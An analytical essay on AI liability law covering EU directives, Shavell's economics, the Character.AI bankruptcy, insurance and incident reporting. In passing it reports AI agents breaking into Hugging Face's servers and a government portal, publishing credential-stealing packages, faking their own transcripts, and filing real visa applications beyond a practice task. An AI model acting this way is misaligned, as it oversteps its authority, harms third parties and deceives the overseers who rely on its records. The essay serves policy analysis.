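The European Commission appointed an expert group on liability and new technologies in 2018, and the group reported on AI in November 2019. Its members, mostly law professors, examined how the member states' liability rules applied to AI's distinctive features. They found that existing law gave victims at least basic protection. But they thought that the complexity and opacity of AI systems, and changes to them after sale, could make it too hard or too expensive for some victims to prove justified claims.

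In a legal audit's terms, this is mostly a remedy and enforcement problem, and the experts' proposals addressed it. They wanted makers to remain liable for defects introduced by updates, and operators of risky technology in public places to be strictly liable. They also proposed letting courts make a presumption in the victim's favor if a company failed to keep the logs it should have kept. They saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

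The Commission turned the report into two proposals in September 2022. The first revised the Product Liability Directive, a general law from 1985. The new version applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It makes several changes that matter for AI:

- Software is a product, including AI software and software that customers use over the internet. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
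- Harm includes medically recognized psychological damage, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely.
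- A maker stays liable for defects that arise from its own updates, or from a failure to supply security updates.

If a teenager in Lyon became seriously ill after months of conversations with a companion chatbot released in 2027, her family wouldn't have to argue about whether the chatbot is a product, a question that has taken up much of the American litigation. They could also ask for the company's test results. The directive shifts some of the burden of proof to the company, but the company could rebut any presumption, and the family would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

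The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, concerned claims that depend on someone's fault, which product liability does not cover. For example, a careless employer's software might reject a job applicant because of her sex. The directive would have helped her get evidence about high-risk systems. If she proved that the employer had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that this breach caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The 27 member states still apply their own national rules to such claims.

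The two proposals may have fared differently because the first updated a law that every member state already had, whereas the second intruded on national rules of fault and proof, which governments guard closely. By 2025 the Commission was also trying to look friendlier to business. This explanation is simpler than the conclusion that amending general law succeeds and AI-specific law fails, though the two proposals fit both. The EU also passed the AI Act, a much more ambitious AI-specific law, while the smaller directive was stuck.

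The revised directive also has limits unrelated to its age. Only individuals can claim under it, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

### How the reviews compare

| Review | Method | Time taken | Main finding | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Treasury, consumer law | Public consultation on one statute | About a year | Broadly adequate | Points to clarify |
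| Australian rapid review | Officials examined one incident | Under 7 weeks | Unpublished | 18 recommendations, no duty yet |
| British Law Commissions | Three consultations on one kind of product | Over 3 years | Driving law assumes a human driver | Act of 2024, not yet fully in force |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | Lawyers' statement of current law | Draft in January 2026 | Ordinary principles apply | Non-binding guidance |
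| Japan's economy ministry | Study group on civil liability | Began in 2025 | Current rules can be applied to AI | Non-binding guidance |
| EU expert group | Comparison of national laws | Over a year | Basic protection, but proof can be too hard | One directive adopted, one withdrawn |

The reviewers' instructions explain part of these results. Reviewers asked to state the current law will usually report that some law applies, because a court has to decide every case one way or the other, while those asked to recommend reforms tend to find things to reform. So the taskforce's and the Japanese ministry's conclusions that existing principles apply to AI don't show that those principles give good results, and the Law Commissions' 75 recommendations don't show that driving law was worse than other areas of law.

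The agreement on civil liability is still meaningful because the reviewers had quite different instructions. Treasury, the taskforce and the EU's experts all thought that general law could compensate many victims of AI, and the British commissioners were satisfied with an existing insurance rule. The reviewers disagreed about how much help victims need with proof. The EU's experts have the better argument, because a right to compensation is of little use to someone who can't get the logs needed to prove a claim.

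The two reviews that looked closely at criminal law were about cars and hacking, and both led to proposals to put duties on the company instead of searching for a guilty human. British officials reached this conclusion before driverless taxis arrived, by reading statutes and working through hypothetical cases, while Australian officials reached it after a hacking incident. The British review took far longer, but Australia's reviewers could have used its main idea at any time after January 2022.

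## Which harms does law applied after the event fail to prevent?

Liability law prevents harm mainly by making companies expect to pay for it. It therefore does little to prevent catastrophes that would cost more than the company owns, or losses so small or so hard to trace that nobody sues.

This limit matters more now because the Trump administration treats liability as a substitute for new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, until recently the White House's "AI czar", argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. It also reports that few precedents establish how careful AI developers must be or how far users share the blame.

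### Four things that decide between liability and regulation

The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when each works better in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which a law journal published in 1984. He pointed to four factors:

- Knowledge: liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever runs the risk. This is an advantage when they understand it better than officials do. A homeowner knows more than any regulator about whether her tree will fall on the neighbor's garage.
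- Ability to pay: a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns.
- Chance of a suit: a company also worries less if victims probably won't sue, or won't be able to prove who hurt them.
- Running costs: inspectors cost money every year, while courts cost money only when somebody gets hurt. But lawsuits are expensive. In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), he cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

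Knowledge mostly favors liability for AI because companies understand their models better than officials do, although their understanding is imperfect. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly thought its test machines were offline. Running costs probably favor liability too. Shavell (2012) adds that a court can look more closely at a company's conduct because it does so only after harm has occurred, while an inspector has to check every company. The case for regulation depends on the other two factors, which are overwhelming for some AI harms.

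### The arithmetic

Suppose an accident would do harm worth L and happens with probability p, so society expects to lose p × L. The company has assets A, and a court holds it liable with probability q. It can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay p × q × min(L, A), where min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) uses the same formula with different letters.

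Suppose an AI incident would cost society $10 billion, and the company responsible could pay at most $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of being made to pay. If the incident happens, the company expects to pay $500 million. It therefore faces only 5 percent of the expected loss, however likely the incident is.

Now suppose that a $20 million precaution would lower p by one percentage point. It saves society $100 million (1 percent of $10 billion) and saves the company $5 million (1 percent of $500 million). A company that cares only about money will skip it. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would persuade it:

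| Situation | What the precaution saves the company | Does it pay $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $5 million | No |
| Courts always hold it liable | $10 million | No |
| Courts double the damages to make up for missed cases | $5 million | No |
| The company owns $5 billion | $25 million | Yes |
| The company owns $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |

When half of all injurers escape liability, the usual remedy is to double the damages. More generally, courts can multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the fraction of injurers held liable. That works well if the company can pay, but here it already can't pay the original damages, so increasing them makes no difference.

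Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because officials can't tell which businesses are the dangerous ones and must set one standard for all of them. In his example, accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability works better than regulation when injurers have $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance of a suit, but regulation works better when they have $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance. In the $70,000 case, using both is better still, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of suits makes the more dangerous businesses do more than the minimum. This supports Gary Marcus's complaint that the choice between liability and regulation is a false one.

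Even the poorer injurers in that example could pay for 60 percent of the worst accident, whereas the company facing a $10 billion catastrophe could pay for only 10 percent of the damage.

### Character.AI runs out of money

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion three years earlier.

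Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs look like the bigger problem, and the company would have been in trouble even without any lawsuits. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media that Bot Mutiny cites.

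Character.ai named the winners of its bankruptcy auction on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

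If Disney pays in cash, the two sales bring in about $45 million. The jury in the Tesla Autopilot case awarded $43 million in compensation for one death and one serious injury. A single verdict of that size against Character Technologies would use up nearly all the money, even if lenders and bankruptcy lawyers took nothing.

Anyone with an unsettled injury claim is now in a weak position. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company. Injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what is left with other ordinary creditors. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company also asks to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the judge agrees, the new owner can run the same app and will generally owe nothing to people the app hurt before the sale,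 who would have to claim against the sale money instead. How much they will get is unknown, and Bot Mutiny found nothing about the injury suits in the early filings it reviewed.

Megan Garcia and the four other plaintiffs who settled in January are probably better off, unless the company still owed them money in October. Later claimants can still try to sue Google, since one company's bankruptcy doesn't normally protect another. But they would have to show that Google was closely involved, and most small AI companies have no partner like Google.

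The bankruptcy is good evidence about compensation, but less so about deterrence. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, while facing both lawsuits and regulators, so legal pressure seems to have changed its behavior even though the company had little money. The change came 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death.

### Catastrophes

The largest AI developers own far more than $1 billion, which makes them easier to deter than the company in the example. But much of a company's value is in its share price, which would collapse after a disaster. The harm could also be far larger than $10 billion. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the losses could run into trillions of dollars, and no company could pay more than a fraction of that.

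This problem is older than AI. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility treats every accident that causes more than $100 million in damage as equally bad, because any of them would bankrupt it.

A successful suit may also be less likely after a catastrophe. Investigators of a pandemic might never establish which AI model the culprit used, or whether he could have caused it without the model. If AI killed a large part of humanity, any lawsuit would be very unlikely.

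### Small losses and hidden causes

If a tax chatbot misreads a rule and costs a million people $30 each, the total loss is $30 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $30. Shavell points out that companies may then skip even very cheap precautions, because people don't sue when a lawsuit would cost them more than the harm did, so the company saves nothing by preventing it.

Class actions are meant to solve this problem, but many companies' terms of service require customers to waive them and arbitrate individually, and the Supreme Court upheld such clauses in 2011. These clauses don't bind public agencies, so a state attorney general can sue on behalf of all million customers under ordinary consumer-protection law. This is mainly an enforcement gap that more money and staff could narrow.

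Law applied after the event does even less to prevent harms that can't be traced to their cause. Shavell's example is lung cancer, which might come from the victim's workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. Similarly, a grandfather who sends money to a scammer using a clone of his grandson's voice may never learn which company's model made the clone. If victims could identify the company in only one case out of a hundred, a court would have to multiply the damages by a hundred to restore the company's incentive to prevent the harm, which no court is likely to do. Raising damages would not help at all if victims could never identify the company.

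Courts have sometimes allowed claims by victims who cannot identify which company's product harmed them. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills each mother had taken. That approach fits voice cloning less well, because voice-cloning models differ while the pills were essentially identical. Dividing damages by market share would make a company with good safeguards pay as much as an equally large one with none.

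### Harm that money can't undo

Liability compensates poorly for harms that money can't undo, such as a teenager's death or the spread of an intimate image that thousands of people have saved. It may still help prevent them, because a company that expected to pay the full value of each death would have a strong reason to avoid causing any.

But this depends on the company estimating the danger correctly before the first death. If the company with the $20 million precaution thought it would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, rather than a full point, it would expect to save only $500,000 and would reject it. Companies learn from early mistakes with ordinary accidents, but when the harm is irreversible, the people hurt by early mistakes don't recover.

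In Shavell's extended model, regulation becomes more useful when officials know of a danger that companies underestimate, and can be worth nothing when companies already exaggerate it. AI companies may well be too optimistic about their own products, but it's less clear that officials are better informed.

### What insurers are doing

Insurance could make up for a company's shortage of assets, since an insurer can pay when the company can't. But a company with few assets has less reason to buy insurance. If the company with $1 billion insured itself against the full $10 billion loss, nine-tenths of the premium would cover damages it would never have paid.

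Insurers have also been moving to limit their coverage of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These affect deployers as much as developers. If a garden shop's policy excludes its chatbot's advice, a customer whose dog is poisoned because of that advice can be compensated only from the shop's own money.

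Insurers most fear many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses together. Insurance works when losses are mostly independent, as house fires are, but a fault in one AI model can harm many of the businesses that use it at the same time.

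Some insurers sell cover for AI risks, mostly smaller and more measurable ones. The Canadian company Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's AI system at the start and insures against its performance later falling well below that level. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3 percent of a $10 billion loss.

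### Can negligence law enforce careful testing?

The table above assumes strict liability. Negligence law gives a stronger incentive, as Shavell showed in 1986, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing.

Suppose the $20 million precaution lowers the chance of the $10 billion catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent. Under strict liability, the company's expected payments fall from $25 million to $20 million, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, they fall from $25 million to zero, and it pays for the precaution.

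A court would very likely say that reasonable care required a $20 million precaution that prevents $100 million of expected harm. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. His test counts the whole harm, including the part the company couldn't pay for. AI Frontiers lists the same considerations for AI, namely foreseeable risk, the gravity of the harm and the burden of safeguards.

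The lack of settled norms for AI testing doesn't rule out liability. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be careless.

This reply needs no new statute, and people who dismiss liability as useless against large risks tend to overlook it. But it fails when the catastrophe is unlikely. If the same precaution lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the company avoids only $10 million in expected payments, so it skips the precaution. In this example, negligence law leads the company to take the precaution only if the initial risk is at least 4 percent, and hopefully few AI projects have that high a chance of causing a $10 billion disaster.

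### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts should make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reaches court, the judge or jury would add punitive damages for the much larger accident that the same conduct risked. The company would then pay while it still had money. Weil also wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI work. The advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it makes a company consider whether to run a dangerous test at all, instead of only how carefully to run it.

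Suppose there are a hundred near misses for every $10 billion catastrophe. Each near miss then represents $100 million of expected harm, which a company with $1 billion can pay. A precaution that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point also prevents one near miss on average. If courts hold the company liable for half of its near misses, the precaution saves it $50 million on average, so it would spend $20 million on the precaution.

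This approach addresses the problem of limited assets, and it suits the break-ins of 2026, where the damage was small and the conduct alarming. It would also give Hugging Face a reason to sue. But someone has to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If the true number is a hundred and a jury guesses ten thousand, the damages shrink to $1 million and the company goes back to skipping the precaution. A kind of catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record on which to base the estimate, and some catastrophes might come without a near miss.

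The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. If the near miss did $2 million of damage, a court could safely add at most about $18 million. The company would then save about $15 million by taking the precaution, including the $5 million from the catastrophe, which is still too little to justify the precaution.

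Judges could adopt part of Weil's plan without legislation. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that condition for near misses. Judges can change the condition where they created it, but many states have written it, or a cap on punitive damages, into statute, and there the legislature would have to act. Either judges or legislatures could also impose strict liability. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers liable for some injuries to non-users even if they had taken considerable care, according to AI Frontiers. A legislature could also replace Weil's damages with a fixed penalty for near misses, so that juries would not have to guess at an amount.

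### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require AI companies to insure against the harm their systems could do. That requirement would certainly need a statute. Shavell (2005) notes similar requirements for insurance or minimum assets in driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. A minimum-asset rule is cruder than an insurance requirement because it shuts out small developers who could afford a fair premium but don't have billions in assets.

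If the law made the company in the example buy $10 billion of cover, and its insurer cut the premium for taking the precaution, the company would take the precaution and save $50 million. But Shavell shows that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, full insurance makes things worse, because the insurer bears all the losses and the company gains nothing by being careful. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason. An AI insurer could check whether a test machine is connected to the internet. It would find it harder to check whether the staff on call take an alert seriously, which is where OpenAI went wrong in June.

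Insurers that are now excluding AI are unlikely to offer anyone $10 billion of cover. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. Under a 1957 law, each reactor operator buys roughly as much private insurance as the market will sell, and all operators must contribute if any reactor has an accident that costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The large AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, and AI companies would surely ask for the same.

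### Chisholm's exception

Shavell's factors also help in applying John Chisholm's exception for dangers that lawmakers can name in advance. A legislator can show that current law falls short, without waiting for an incident, if the harm would far exceed what any developer could pay or if victims could never trace it to its source. By this standard, some rules against catastrophic AI harm qualify today. They would require new statutes, except where an agency already has the power it needs, as the California DMV does over driverless cars.

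New York's RAISE Act addressed specific dangers that liability does little to prevent. As AI Frontiers described the bill in 2025, it named dangers such as mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, applied only to models that took vast resources to develop, and required written safety protocols before release. The governor signed a weaker version that December. Chisholm could still reasonably doubt that written protocols are the right remedy.

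He could also question the probabilities. Lowering the risk of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 million, but lowering it by a thousandth of a point is worth only $100,000. For most AI safeguards, nobody yet knows which figure is closer.

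## What does existing law need in order to get a fair test?

A law can look inadequate only because nobody applied it. In San Bruno, the police never wrote a ticket, so no court decided whether Waymo counted as a "driver." Unnoticed harm can also make a law look adequate. New York City's single finding of noncompliance with its hiring-software law would have looked like good news if state auditors hadn't checked the same companies.

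Existing law gets a fair test only if people learn about the incident and can obtain evidence of what happened, someone is willing and able to bring a case, and no immunity blocks it. The AI break-ins of 2026 fully met few of these conditions.

### Who has to report an AI incident?

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American companies have no general duty to report dangerous behavior by their AI. Some general laws cover part of the problem. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But an AI agent can break into another company's server without triggering either duty.

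The EU and California both have AI-specific reporting duties. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why this may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

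- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On a literal reading of EU law, an attack by about 700 agents on another company, Hugging Face, wasn't a serious incident. The agents hurt nobody physically, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

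The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and one of their examples is a model that copies its own parameters out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that the duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The inference is a bit weak, because in the Commission's example the model itself is what leaves the secure environment, and Hugging Face's servers aren't part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice supports LawAI's reading better. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI did, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it "directly or indirectly". However, neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

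It's also uncertain whether the duty applies to models that a company uses only internally. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting anything.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

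California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a clearer but narrower definition. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control over a model count as "critical safety incidents" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

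| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident", with a disputed meaning | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | The company's own decision |
| Which models | The most powerful ones, perhaps only if on the EU market | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI reported it | No report required | OpenAI published it a day after tracing it |
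| Who finds out | The AI Office | State officials, while the public gets yearly totals | Everyone, but only what the company chooses to tell |

Voluntary disclosure has been more useful than one might expect. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model it had told to fill in a practice government form had found the real one on a State Department website when the practice form failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

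But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it eventually described to California's attorney general. Voluntary disclosure also makes candid companies look worse than silent ones. We know Anthropic's rate of break-ins because it searched its test records and published what it found, whereas a company that never searched would have nothing to publish.

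### A new law to test the old ones

Nobody can tell whether existing law covers an incident without knowing the facts. If no law makes the company reveal them, existing law will seem adequate because nobody knows about the harm. People who want to apply existing law before writing new rules may therefore need a new reporting statute first. NHTSA used its general powers to create a reporting duty for driverless cars, but no American agency has comparable powers over general-purpose models.

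They could accept such a statute without giving up much. A reporting duty doesn't dictate how anyone builds a model, and the law need not mention AI. It could require a company whose software enters someone else's computer without permission to tell the owner within three days of finding out. That would have covered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It would also inform the victim, who can't sue over a break-in that only state officials know about.

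Near misses are harder to define neutrally. LawAI wants California to list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and to require a report whether or not any harm follows. The proposal would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to detect such events, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking. Even OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

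The best argument against a reporting duty is that companies will investigate less if every report becomes evidence against them. Aviation regulators address this by waiving some penalties for people who report, and LawAI suggests something similar for AI. The protection should cover regulators' fines but not victims' claims. If reporting also barred those claims, we would learn about more incidents but couldn't find out how liability law applies to them.

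### Getting the evidence

Proving a case takes more than knowing that an incident happened. Under SB 53, a developer can comply with a few lines giving the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and any internal use of the model. The law doesn't let California's emergency office demand a technical investigation. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation, and GovAI notes that the voluntary ones into this year's incidents left important questions unanswered.

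Courts can demand much more. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized chat logs. But plaintiffs generally get internal records only after filing a complaint, which must already contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Megan Garcia knew what the chatbot had written to her son, but a company that finds an intruder in its servers may not know that it was an AI agent, or that someone at the developer had dismissed an alert.

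An agent's records may also be unreliable. According to LawAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked their transcripts. A court would then need other evidence, such as network logs, which the developer may delete in the ordinary course of business. LawAI proposes that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years and that California be able to work with outside experts to examine the systems involved. These would be new powers over AI developers, but accident investigators have long had similar powers over airlines.

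### A victim who doesn't want to sue

Hugging Face knows who attacked it and has a published account of how. In a CNN interview in July, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the attack a crime. But when the interviewer asked about legal action, he answered, "We don't want to." He said Hugging Face was a "tiny startup" of about 200 people with neither the legal resources nor the will to spend its time on lawsuits.

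Delangue had asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defenses. He said the two companies were having "good conversations" and that OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

This is a sensible position for Hugging Face. A negligence suit might recover the cost of cleaning up its servers, which is probably far less than $100 million, after years of litigation against a company it works with. If OpenAI gives Hugging Face anything partly because it fears a suit, existing law will have had some effect without a court being involved. But nobody else would learn whether the claim was valid, and a smaller victim with less to offer OpenAI couldn't expect the same treatment.

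Public enforcers matter more when victims have good reasons not to sue, because enforcers don't depend on the developer's goodwill and can seek an order that protects the next victim.

### Staff, money and arbitration

American enforcement agencies are small compared with the companies they would be suing. The FTC's 2025 budget, which covered both antitrust and consumer protection, was about $426 million. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors would fund the agency at that level for about three and a half years. In May 2025, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut its staff from about 1,315 to about 1,100. The agency had more than 1,700 employees in the late 1970s.

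The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would have to bring any case over a talking teddy bear, had about $151 million and 500 employees. NHTSA shrank from about 770 people to about 550 in 2025 but has still investigated Waymo's school-bus problem, so a small agency can do useful work when companies have to send it reports. The Justice Department is much larger, but it hasn't disclosed how many people its new AI task force will have or what it will cost (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*).

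Private plaintiffs face a different obstacle, arbitration. Many AI companies' terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator, who usually decides them out of public view and with very limited rights of appeal. In September 2025 a Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company relied on terms he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Character.AI denied claiming that its liability to her was limited to $100.

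Even a fair arbitration doesn't help settle the law, because the decision doesn't bind any court and outsiders may never see it. If most injured chatbot users went to arbitration, courts would have few chances to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

Arbitration clauses generally bind only people who agreed to them, so OpenAI couldn't use its ChatGPT terms to force a stranger into arbitration because its agents entered that person's server. Minors can often cancel their contracts, although courts disagree about how this applies to arbitration. The clauses can also become expensive for a company when many people use them at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers individually, as its own contract required, which meant more than $9 million in fees.

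Congress could also let people who allege injuries to children go to court despite an arbitration clause, as it did in 2022 for people who allege sexual harassment or assault. This would let more chatbot cases reach a judge, and the law would not need to mention AI.

### Do AI companies want an exemption?

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the AI labs of asking the government for a "liability shield" while warning about a 10 percent chance of destroying the world, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He said the administration wouldn't provide one and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denies that it needs an exemption.

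"Liability shield" could mean several things. A company might want protection only when it has met a federal safety standard, or only when a customer misuses its model. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is fairly narrow. It would protect a developer when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use its products and make a mistake, provided the developer has published certain information about the model and hasn't been reckless.

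Exemptions from liability are sometimes reasonable. In 1986 Congress protected vaccine makers from most suits over side effects, but it also created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. An AI exemption with no such fund would leave victims to bear the loss. It would also end the test of existing law, since a court that dismisses a case because of an immunity never has to decide whether the company was careless. Section 230 already creates some uncertainty about whether courts will reach that question.

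Bessent's refusal is therefore important, and it is more consistent than supporting both existing law and an exemption from it. But only Congress can grant or refuse a broad exemption from state liability law, so his promise gives less assurance than it seems to.

### Would overriding state AI laws also override liability law?

Chatbot suits and negligence claims rest mostly on state law, so a federal law that overrides state AI laws could weaken the law the administration wants to rely on. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in exchange for support for child-safety legislation, but had no bill text yet. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI the day the article was published.

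Whether ordinary liability law would survive a federal act that overrides state law depends on the act's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. A federal act stopped states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment, but the Supreme Court held that this phrase didn't cover ordinary damages claims, so he could sue. The act in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the medical-device case, instead barred state "requirements", and the Court held that it blocked damages claims.

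The AI moratorium that the House passed in 2025 used the words "law or regulation", so most negligence claims would probably have survived it. A later compromise draft by Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn exempted general laws, including judge-made law, but only if they didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company facing a $200 million verdict would argue that the burden was undue.

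Federal safety standards can block claims too. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her 1987 car was defective because it had no airbag. The federal act said that meeting its standards didn't exempt a carmaker from liability, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim, five to four, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. If Congress wrote testing rules for AI models, a developer that passed the tests could similarly argue that the rules block claims against it.

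A bill that leaves liability law unchanged should say so clearly, and state that damages claims remain available even against companies that meet federal standards. It should also address state laws like California's AB 316, which adjusts liability law but applies only to AI, because a ban on state "AI laws" could easily remove it.

### The administration's words and its cases

The administration has said that existing law is enough. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks agrees that liability works better than new rules. President Trump said the criminal and civil justice system could handle bad behavior by AI (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). He then set up the Super Intelligence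 Force, a White House AI task force.

Federal officials have been much slower to use that law against the developers of the most advanced models.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Effect on a developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| October 9 | The Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately | Unclear, since it threatened only unspecified consequences |
| November 5 | The Justice Department announced a task force on AI crimes and lawsuits | None until it brings a case |
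| Mid-November | The Super Intelligence Force reportedly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability | Would reduce it |
| December 3 | The Justice Department issued guidance on corporate compliance | Matters mainly once prosecutors have a case |
| December 3 | The task force and AI companies set deadlines for a voluntary accord | None directly |

The October statement said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but no general federal law requires this. Hoefer writes that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, then got the job of designing a reporting process, and that federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

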